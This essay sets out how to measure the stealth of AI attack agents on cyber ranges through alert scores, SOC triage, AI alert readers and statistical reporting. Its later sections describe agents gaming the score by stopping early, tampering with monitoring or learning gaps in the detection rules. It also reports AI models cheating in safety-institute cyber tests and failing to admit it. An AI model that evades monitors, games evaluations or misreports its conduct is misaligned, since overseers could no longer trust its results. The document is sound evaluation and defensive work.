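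The sample changes as products change, however, which makes comparisons over time difficult. Between MITRE's 2020 and 2022 rounds, the average share of recorded steps that raised alerts rose from 69.8 to 85.5 per cent. The two rounds used different attacks, so better products may not explain the whole increase. But an evaluator who compared an older agent's original score with a newer agent's could easily mistake improved detection for worse stealth.

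Using both approaches takes little extra work once the telemetry is available. The reference set supplies the main score, and the sample shows how often the ranking holds under other rules. If agent A has the lower reference score but scores lower under only 11 of 20 realistic rule sets, evaluators shouldn't call it the stealthier agent without naming the rules.

Evaluators will eventually need to replace the reference set, and saved telemetry lets them do so without losing the older results. In a constructed example, an agent scored 40 under the old reference set, and a newer agent scores 50 under its replacement. When the evaluators replay the older attack through the new rules, it scores 65, so the newer agent is the quieter of the two under the same rules.

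## Checking the score against what defenders notice

A fixed rule set makes alert scores comparable between agents, but defenders may still ignore the alerts. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had bought a few months earlier recognised the malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives* that Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's security staff had also switched off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically.

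An evaluator would have recorded at least one severe alert for this attack, yet the attackers could carry on as if nobody had noticed them. An alert score measures only whether the tools raised an alert. To stop an intruder, someone also has to read the alert, understand it and act before the intruder finishes.

Many alerts never reach a person. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how software filters and ranks alerts, groups related ones and adds information for the analyst. Tier 1 analysts then decide which of the remaining alerts to escalate to tier 2 analysts for fuller investigation, so an alert can drop out at any of these points.

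### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues studied what analysts think of the alerts they receive. They surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs and used the answers to plan interviews with 21 staff at seven SOCs, five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India. They recruited through their own contacts and senior managers, so the sample isn't representative. But the last two interviews produced no new themes, which suggests more interviews at similar SOCs would have added little.

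In the survey, 14 of the 20 participants agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of the SOC's alarms that were false positives, and the team still had to look at every alarm. One survey participant found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, but another found real threats in 50 of every 200.

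Part of the problem is that "false positive" can mean two things. Analysts used "false alarm" for an alert with no security-related event behind it. They distinguished this from a benign trigger, which is a correct detection of legitimate activity. One interviewee gave the example of rules that detect outdated versions of Java, which are always correct but produce many alerts because many companies still run a lot of old Java. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99 per cent to benign triggers, which were also the largest group in Yang and colleagues' later count.

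The distinction between the two isn't always clear. The same interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off a rule for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database.

A better rule could prevent the furniture alert, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the network. In the survey, 58 per cent said they used their awareness of normal network activity to process alerts, and 47 per cent said they used the severity rating. An analyst who has closed the same Java alert every day for a year will probably also close it when an intruder causes it. Severity weights don't account for this effect, but fidelity weights measured on realistic quiet runs can.

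Escalation also depends on incentives. Some interviewees whose SOCs monitored other organisations' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of fines. One SOC could therefore escalate alerts that another would not.

### How many alerts people investigate

The investigation-based weights described earlier require the share of alerts that analysts investigate at each severity level. Recent research tends to report workloads instead, and the figures are inconsistent. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, notes that no standard benchmark exists and that reported volumes range from a few hundred to well over 10,000 alerts a day. It also cites a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest organisations near 1,000. The sources probably counted different things, such as raw alerts in one and filtered alerts in another.

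*SherAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for investigating attacks, gives more useful figures from one SOC. The SOC received thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds of high-priority alerts still needed manual investigation after filtering and merging. Analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert. If "hundreds" means 300 and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes 75 hours a day, which would require more than nine analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break.

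The chance that anyone in such a SOC investigates a given low-severity alert must be small, but the paper doesn't measure it. Evaluators who need the figure will have to get it from a SOC's case records.

### Right answers without reasons

Analysts can also misjudge the alerts they do read. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six unlabeled cases from that SOC's own records. The cases contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 events. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm, and to explain why.

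The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83 per cent). They recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 decisions and the four false alarms in 41 of 48. But only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. In one case, developers' ordinary traffic had set off the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why.

These results probably overstate what the same analysts would catch on a normal day, because Moosmann and colleagues had already picked the cases out of the queue for them. One answer, "action was prevented, it is OK", also shows how an analyst can dismiss a useful alert, since a blocked action may still mean that an intruder is on the network.

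Even the answers the study counts as correct are open to dispute. Its main table lists odd traffic from a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across servers, as a trivial false positive, but a footnote labels it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. The researchers marked three analysts wrong for treating the alarm as real.

### AI systems that read alerts

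An AI system can read alerts that a human team would never get to, and several studies published in 2026 tested how well language models judge them. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, included 135 alerts in SIABENCH, a benchmark of security analysts' tasks. They split recorded traffic from two public data sets into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran the detection tools Snort and Suricata on them. Each model received one alert at a time with the traffic it came from, could run analysis tools, and had to decide whether the alert was a true or a false positive.

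| Model | True positives recognised | False positives recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5 made no errors on the 80 false positives, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly escalated 3.7 per cent of false positives, it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting 80 in a row right. In a SOC with 1,000 false positives a day, a 3.7 per cent error rate would mean 37 wrong escalations a day, compared with about 88 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate.

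The task is also easier than spotting a stealthy intruder. The attacks included password guessing, floods of traffic and botnets, which tend to stand out in recorded traffic. Some of the false positives came from pieces of traffic that were entirely harmless, so a model could label them correctly by classifying the whole piece, without interpreting the alert.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models much less information, using an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model judged the alert 100 times with half an hour of logs from a web server under attack, and 100 times with half an hour of harmless logs. When the models had only the alert and a short summary of the network logs, none ever identified the attack. When they could search the logs, they identified it in 81 to 100 per cent of runs, and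 they called the harmless logs malicious in only two of 400 runs.

The models could also answer "uncertain", and GPT-5-mini did so for all 100 harmless runs. If a person has to check every uncertain case, GPT-5-mini would have escalated every run, with or without an attack, and its decisions would be useless for measuring stealth. Claude 3 Haiku did much better, clearing 89 of its harmless runs. However, the 100 repetitions test each model's consistency on one attack and are weak evidence of how it would do on others.

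AI triage did much worse in Canale's simulated company, where harmless activity often resembles an attack. Google's Gemini 4 cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. A cheaper Gemini model lost 17 attacks the same way. A redesigned system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and grouped the rest better before passing them to Gemini 4. It lost no attacks in the first three simulated periods but lost four in the next three.

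The results come from one author's simulation, but the test is closer to SOC work than SIABENCH is, because the model had to judge a stream of ambiguous cases. Canale also found that text an attacker controls can mislead a triage model, so evaluators who use AI readers should check whether a missed attack was quiet or misled the AI reader.

### When every alert has a reader

In the hypothetical comparison from the section on weights, agent A's 40 low alerts were less likely to prompt an investigation than agent B's three serious ones, as long as analysts opened fewer than about 5.6 per cent of low alerts. If an AI system reads every alert, A's chance of discovery depends on how the system interprets them.

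A monitoring system that judges 40 low-severity alerts separately may close them all as harmless, but one that considers them together could reach a different conclusion. Suppose each alert is only 1.2 times as likely during an attack as at other times, and the odds of an attack start at 1 to 1,000. If the alerts are independent, they multiply those odds by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, which gives a 60 per cent chance that an attack is under way. If they are mostly repeats and contain only five independent pieces of evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2.5 and the chance is only about 0.25 per cent.

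A defender that reads and remembers every alert can therefore detect an agent from many low-severity alerts, if they are different enough from each other. To model such a defender, evaluators should give low-severity alerts more weight than a steep severity scale does, and merge repeated alerts strictly.

Canale's simulation suggests that the method of combining alerts greatly affects how many attacks are detected. With ten false positives allowed a day, adding up the signals found 2 per cent of attacks. A method that gave less weight to rules that fire often found 49 per cent, probably because busy accounts no longer built up high totals from harmless activity. This method also detected 70 per cent of cases in which three faint anomalies affected the same person or machine, though without that limit on false positives.

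An AI model can also process alerts faster than an analyst. An analyst who spends 10 to 20 minutes on each alert would need 7 to 13 hours for A's 40. Gemini 4 took about six seconds per alert in Canale's tests, so it could process all 40 in about four minutes, perhaps while the agent was still running.

### A blind test of the score

Evaluators can run a blind test of whether an alert score predicts discovery. They take the alerts from attack runs and from quiet runs of the same length, remove obvious clues such as a machine named "attacker", and shuffle the runs. Analysts or an AI triage system then decide which runs to escalate, without being told which were attacks.

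The readers need roughly the information that a SOC would have. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts had their normal tools and a database of the company's machines, and the cases were several weeks old so that nobody would remember them. Nobody has years of experience with a test range, so evaluators should supply a list of machines, scheduled jobs and recent changes. Without it, readers may escalate routine activity, such as a nightly backup, as a possible attack.

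Quiet runs, which contain no attack, should outnumber attack runs, and the people reviewing them shouldn't know the proportion. If half the runs contain attacks, reviewers will soon learn to expect them. Even with four quiet runs for every attack run, attacks are far more common than in real life, but a realistic ratio would require too many quiet runs to be feasible.

Readers should see the alerts in the order they arrived and be able to escalate at any point. Evaluators record the time of each escalation, the alerts that prompted it and the reader's explanation. An escalation counts as a detection only if it concerns something the agent did. It counts as timely only if it left enough time for someone to respond before the agent reached its goal.

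Evaluators must fix the weights and the merging rule on one set of runs and test the score on another. The test set should include agents and attack methods that the first set didn't contain. Canale's best tuned detection method found 97 per cent of attacks of types available during tuning, but only 30 per cent of attacks of types written afterwards. Alert weights could also fail on attacks that weren't available when the weights were chosen.

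The main comparison should use only the attack runs, because a score that separates attacks from quiet runs perfectly could still fail to distinguish a stealthy agent from a noisy one. Suppose readers escalate four attack runs, with scores of 7, 20, 25 and 60, and miss four others, with scores of 4, 9, 12 and 31. If each escalated run is paired with each missed run, the escalated run has the higher score in 11 of the 16 pairs, or 69 per cent. A score unrelated to escalation would get about 50 per cent.

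Eight runs are far too few, because a standard approximation puts the 95 per cent interval at roughly 30 to 100 per cent. If analysts escalated 40 attack runs and missed 40, the same result would have an interval of about 57 to 80 per cent, which excludes 50 per cent. Adding 320 quiet runs would give each analyst 400 runs to judge, which would take 33 hours at the five minutes per case that Moosmann and colleagues allowed.

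An AI reader could judge the runs much faster than human analysts and could judge each run several times. Repeated judgments are useful because Gemini 4's answers varied even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. But a study with only AI readers tests whether the score predicts an AI's decisions, not a human's, so human analysts should judge at least some of the same runs.

If the evaluators have converted the score into a probability of investigation, they can use the same study to compare that probability with the share of runs that readers escalate.

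### What would count against the score

Evaluators should decide before the study which results would make them abandon or change the score. The score would fail most clearly if, in a large study, escalated runs scored higher than missed runs in only about half of the pairs, though the same result in a small study would be inconclusive.

Even if a severity-weighted score predicts escalation, evaluators should use a simpler measure when it predicts escalation equally well on new runs, because the weights then add nothing. The simpler measure could be a plain count of merged alerts or the severity of the worst alert.

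It would be especially damaging if people reading the alerts often escalated low-scoring runs, because evaluators use low scores to call agents stealthy. This could happen if they regularly recognised an intruder from a single alert that adds little to the score. High-scoring runs that they miss are also a problem, but in those cases the score understates the agent's stealth instead of overstating it.

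If the score predicts analysts' decisions poorly, evaluators need to check whether those decisions are reliable before concluding that the score is at fault. No score could predict them well if analysts escalate runs without an attack as often as runs with one, or if two analysts rarely agree about the same run. Including a few obvious attacks would reveal analysts who aren't paying attention.

### Recorded alerts or live defenders

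A blind test still leaves out much of what defenders do. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 participants agreed that analysts can spot anomalies that automated systems miss, and 11 said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition instead of alerts. Live defenders can search the raw logs, ask an administrator about a strange login, or lock an account and force the agent to change its plan. A test with live defenders therefore more directly measures whether an organisation would catch the agent.

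Measuring what defenders notice is harder to repeat than calculating an alert score. In *Synthetic APTs*, detection times for the same imitated group could differ by more than an hour between two AI defenders. Human teams learn what to expect, so comparing two agents fairly would take many exercises, preferably with new defenders each time, and the cost rises quickly. An alert score costs very little per run once the range is working, and anyone with the saved data can recalculate it.

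Alert scores are usually the better choice for comparing many agents or successive versions of one agent. Live defenders are worth the expense when someone wants to claim that a particular kind of organisation would or wouldn't catch an agent. They are also better when agents use legitimate administration tools or interfere with the monitoring, because the alerts may then miss most of what the agents did.

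An evaluator who can run only a few live exercises should test the agents that succeeded with the lowest alert scores. If defenders catch those agents quickly, the score leaves out something that people notice.

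## Comparing agents and reporting the result

An agent can get a low alert score by achieving very little. If it gives up after one failed login, it may raise a single alert, while an agent that takes over the whole network has to get past many more monitored machines. Evaluators therefore have to consider alerts and progress together.

### Agents that fail early

Dawson and Wood used language models to judge stealth, but their results show the same problem. Arcee's model Trinity Large Thinking had the best average stealth score on the tasks it solved, 0.843 out of 1, but it succeeded in only 47 of 115 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.656 and succeeded in 95 of 117 runs. Dawson and Wood rank models by "safe success rate", the share of valid runs in which the agent solves the task and the judges find no stealth failure. Opus 4.8 ranks first at 53.8 per cent, and Trinity ties for last at 34.8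 per cent.

An average over solved tasks can also mislead because some tasks are easier to solve quietly. In one of the 14 tasks, every run succeeded without a stealth failure. In another, agents succeeded in 70.4 per cent of runs, and the judges found a stealth failure in every successful run. A model that solved only tasks like the first would get an excellent average without being any more careful than other models.

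Runs in which the agent does nothing are even more misleading. Dawson and Wood first used GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary whose content filter sometimes blocked the prompt, and the model took no action in 50 of 70 runs. An alert score would have made those 50 runs look perfectly stealthy. Dawson and Wood excluded them and tested the model again with direct access. They kept runs in which an agent used up its allowed steps, but counted those as failures. The same rule would work for alert scores, as long as evaluators report how many runs they excluded.

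### Adjusting for time and progress

In a hypothetical example, a range has 32 milestones that agents must reach in order. Agent A reaches milestone 3, gets stuck, and stops after eight hours, having raised 4 alerts. Agent B reaches milestone 30 in ten hours and raises 20 alerts. By milestone 3, A had raised 3 alerts and B had raised 1.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Quieter agent | What the measure favours |
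|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total alerts | 4 | 20 | A | Stopping early |
| Alerts per hour | 0.5 | 2 | A | Working slowly |
| Alerts per milestone | 1.33 | 0.67 | B | Getting far, especially through quiet stages |
| Alerts up to milestone 3 | 3 | 1 | B | A quiet start |

Alerts per hour is a poor measure of stealth because idle time lowers it. If B had sat idle for another ten hours, its rate would have halved to one alert an hour, although defenders would have had the same 20 alerts and more time to read them.

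Alerts per milestone accounts for B's progress, but it depends on how finely the evaluators divide the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of AISI's "The Last Ones" into nine milestones. Suppose evaluators also regroup the constructed range into nine larger milestones, of which A has completed two and B eight. A then has 2 alerts per milestone and B has 2.5, so A looks quieter. The ratio is also undefined for an agent that never reaches a milestone.

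Counting alerts up to the last milestone that both agents reached is the fairest of the four comparisons, because both have done the same work by then. However, it leaves out 27 of B's 30 milestones and the alert that A raised while it was stuck. Evaluators can recover some of this information by plotting each agent's cumulative alerts against the milestones it reached. They can also adapt Dawson and Wood's measure by reporting the share of runs that reach a chosen milestone with no more than a chosen number of alerts. They should choose the milestone and the alert limit before the first run.

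Evaluators also need to check how an agent reached its milestones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an agent with 19 of the 27 flags on a commercial training range had looked up published solutions instead of breaking in. Looking up an answer is unlikely to set off the range's detection rules, so counting these flags would make the agent seem both more capable and stealthier than it is.

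### Uncertainty across runs

Tests on cyber ranges usually have few runs. In AISI's results, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If the two models had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time.

Alert counts can vary much more than success rates, so evaluators should publish the count for every run. Suppose an agent's ten runs produce 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 60 alerts. The average is 10, but nine of the ten runs produce fewer, so a reader who sees only the average would overestimate the number of alerts in a typical run.

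The run is the right unit for measuring uncertainty because alerts from the same run may share a cause, and 60 of the 100 alerts here came from one run. The standard deviation between the ten runs is 17.7, so the standard error of the average (the typical error from chance) is 17.7/√10 = 5.6. Treating all 100 alerts as independent events would understate the standard error as √100/10 = 1, for a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 12.

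Evaluators can get an interval by resampling whole runs, just as they resample rule families, and averaging each draw of ten. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages lies between about 4 and 21. The interval is so wide because the run with 60 alerts is missing from 35 per cent of the draws and appears two or more times in 26 per cent. It is also rough, because ten runs give little information about how often such extreme runs occur.

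Related errors are common in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for their grouping by passage. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups to account for such grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. The correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

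Paired conditions make a comparison more precise without extra runs. Evaluators give both agents the same set of conditions, such as starting accounts and schedules of office activity, and subtract one agent's count from the other's within each condition. If both counts rise on busy days, the subtraction removes that shared variation. For averages over *n* pairs,

variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*,

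where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two counts rise and fall together. If the agents' counts are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

With more than two agents, readers need an interval for each pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that a single error bar per model can't generally be used for every comparison. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and if none of them really differed, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. *evalci* corrects for this across all pairs, including those an evaluator might not have planned to report.

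Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop adding runs. If they stop as soon as one agent looks stealthier, the difference will sometimes be due to luck. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. For an alert score, evaluators could decide in advance to stop when the interval for the difference between agents is narrower than, say, six alerts.

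Evaluators can check the whole procedure with a null test, a method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. They compare two batches of runs by the same agent as if the batches came from different agents. If such comparisons often find a difference, the uncertainty intervals are too narrow or something other than the agent changed between the batches.

### When no run raises a serious alert

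Suppose none of an agent's ten runs raises a high-severity alert. Let *p* be the chance that a run raises at least one. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten raise none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

An agent that raises no high-severity alerts in ten runs may still raise one in as many as 26 per cent of its runs. This is a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, since any higher rate would produce ten clean runs less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound is 45 per cent after five clean runs and 9.5 per cent after 30. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the bound below 5 per cent.

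Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", sets the upper bound at 3/*n*, or 30 per cent for ten runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula that also allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 in the formula above gives an upper bound of 21 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

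A result of zero also makes small differences between agents look larger than they are. If agent A raises a high-severity alert in 0 of 10 runs and agent B does so in 2 of 10, B seems noisier, but even if the agents are equally likely to raise one, when exactly two of the 20 runs have such an alert, both will be B's 24 per cent of the time.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, and for how long. Alert counts for AI agents similarly depend on the detection stack. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff ran agents against a separate copy of the institute's cloud platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic.

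The 26 per cent bound applies only to similar runs on the same stack. If all ten runs ended at milestone 3, the bound does not cover alerts an agent would raise later in the attack.

### Gaming the score

An alert score becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose 20 versions would each average 10 alerts per run in the long term, but their measured averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the 20 measured averages will typically be about 4.4. Developers who publish that figure will seem to have cut alerts by more than half, even though the chosen version is no stealthier than the others. Evaluators can correct this by testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new runs.

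Training an agent on the score creates a harder problem, because it reinforces any behaviour that lowers the score. The agent might learn to stop before the stages that usually raise alerts, to interfere with the monitoring tools, or to favour actions that the deployed rules do not cover.

Some models already break the rules of a test without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models cheated in AISI's cyber tests at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found that models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, so evaluators need to check the logs. These tests did not involve alert scores, but they are a good reason to expect similar behaviour from an agent whose training depends on an alert score.

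Requiring a minimum level of progress prevents agents from scoring well by stopping early, and copies of the records outside the agent's reach help to reveal tampering. Neither helps when an agent has learned the gaps in one set of detection rules. To address that, evaluators should withhold some rules from the agent's developers and score the agent on both the withheld rules and the rest.

In a hypothetical example, an agent averages 30 alerts under the published rules and 15 under the held-back rules before training, and 10 and 14 after. Its alerts fell by two-thirds under the published rules but barely changed under the held-back rules, so the agent has mostly adapted to the published rules. If both scores had fallen by two-thirds, the improvement would probably carry over to at least some other detection stacks.

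The held-back rules have to cover similar stages of the attack to the published rules but detect them in different ways. Near-copies of the published rules would give almost the same result, and rules for stages that the agent never reaches would give no result. The evaluators should also report held-back scores rarely and only as totals, because developers can learn something about the rules from every result.

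Outsiders can't check the rules while they are secret. Before the test, evaluators can publish a cryptographic hash of the rule file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). They can then publish the rules themselves after switching to new ones.

### A complete report

In this constructed example, evaluators compare agents F and G on a range with 32 milestones. Both agents have the same tools and the same instructions to copy a file from a research server and avoid raising alerts. The detection stack has a SIEM, an EDR product and an NDR tool, all in detect-only mode with fixed rule versions. The evaluators have raised the alert ceiling to 10,000 per rule run, and no rule comes near it.

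Each agent has one run in each of ten conditions, which differ in starting account and office activity. Every count covers five hours, including a 30-minute wait for late alerts. The evaluators merge alerts that share a rule, source and host and occur within one hour of the first. One other run crashed before the agent's first action, so they repeated it and mention the crash in the report.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
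|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, merged alerts | 27 | 35 | 30 | 24 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 41 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| G, merged alerts | 36 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 50 | 40 | 42 | 52 | 36 | 39 | 41 |
| G minus F | 9 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In 100 quiet hours, divided into 20 five-hour pieces, the network produces an average of four merged alerts an hour, or 20 per piece. Subtracting 20 from each agent's average count leaves 12 excess alerts for F and 21 for G. The counts in the quiet pieces have a variance of 24, and F's ten counts have a variance of 25.6. F's excess therefore has a standard error of √(25.6/10 + 24/20) = 1.9 and a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 16. G's interval is about 16 to 26.

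The agents differ by nine alerts, and the quiet rate doesn't affect this difference because all the runs have the same length. The paired interval is 7 to 11. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to about 3 to 15.

| Average per run | F | G | Quieter agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw alerts | 310 | 120 | G |
| Merged alerts | 32 | 41 | F |
| Excess alerts | 12 | 21 | F |
| Excess low, medium, high and critical alerts | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 16, 4, 1, 0 | Depends on the weights |
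| Score with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 22 | 28 | F |
| Score with weights 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | 246 | 156 | G |
| Excess under another vendor's rules | 14 | 25 | F |
| Excess under a public rule set | 18 | 30 | F |
| Excess under high and critical rules only | 2 | 1 | G |
| Excess under held-back rules | 9 | 10 | Unresolved |
| Milestones reached, out of 32 | 12 | 26 | – |
| Excess alerts per milestone | 1.0 | 0.8 | G |
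| Excess alerts up to milestone 9 | 7 | 6 | Unresolved |

F has more raw alerts because it repeats failed logins, but its excess alerts are fewer and more serious than the other agent's. The agents therefore fail the cumulative-count test, and no ranking holds for every sensible set of weights. The order changes when each severity level counts more than about 3.2 times as much as the one below it. Neither agent raises a critical alert in ten runs, so the upper bound on each agent's chance of raising one is 26 per cent per run.

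Milestone 9 is the last one that all 20 runs reached. On average, F took two hours to reach it and raised 15 merged alerts, of which the quiet rate accounts for eight. G took one hour and raised ten, of which the quiet rate accounts for four. That leaves seven alerts for F and six for G, so the difference, G minus F, is −1, with a paired interval of −4 to 2. Before the test, the evaluators had decided to call the agents equally quiet only if the whole interval lay within three alerts of zero. The interval includes zero but extends below −3, so they can't claim that the agents differ or that they are equally quiet.

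The data support this conclusion: "On this detection stack, F raised about nine fewer merged alerts than G in a five-hour run (95 per cent interval 7 to 11) but made less than half as much progress. We found no clear difference up to milestone 9. The ranking changes if serious alerts count much more than minor ones."

These results do not show that F is stealthier than G or that most security teams would miss it. F may have raised fewer alerts only because it got stuck sooner. It also raised twice as many high-severity alerts as G, and nobody tested whether a security team would notice either agent.

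A report should also list conditions that could have changed the result in either direction. Help Net Security reports several that AISI disclosed for its Zero Energy range. For instance, the range ran without Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. Turning it on could make credential theft harder and might change which alerts the agents trigger.

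### Checklist for a published alert score

A reader can use these questions to judge a published score. If the report omits the instructions, detection mode or rules, the reader can't compare its score with one from another laboratory.

- What did the evaluators tell the agent? The report should give the model version, tools, time limit and full instructions, and explain whether alerts carried a penalty. Dawson and Wood never mentioned stealth to their agents, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues asked for it.
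- Did the tools only detect, or could they also block? With blocking, the report should give the time of the first block in each run.
- Which tools, rule versions and logging settings were in place, and which protections were off?
- Did any rule reach an alert ceiling or an hourly limit?
- What was the merging rule, and did the evaluators choose it before the first attack?
- How many quiet hours did they record, and did those hours include administration, backups and other work that sets off rules?
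- How many runs did they start, how many did they exclude, and what was the count in each of the others?
- Does the interval come from variation between whole runs? A total from one run has no such interval.
- How far did each agent get, and how many alerts had it raised by the last milestone that they all reached?
- Are there counts for each severity level, so that a reader can apply different weights?
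- Does the ranking hold under other rule sets, including rules that the agent's developers had never had access to?
- Did anyone test whether people or AI systems reading the alerts noticed the attack?
- Can outsiders obtain the alerts and telemetry and recalculate the score?
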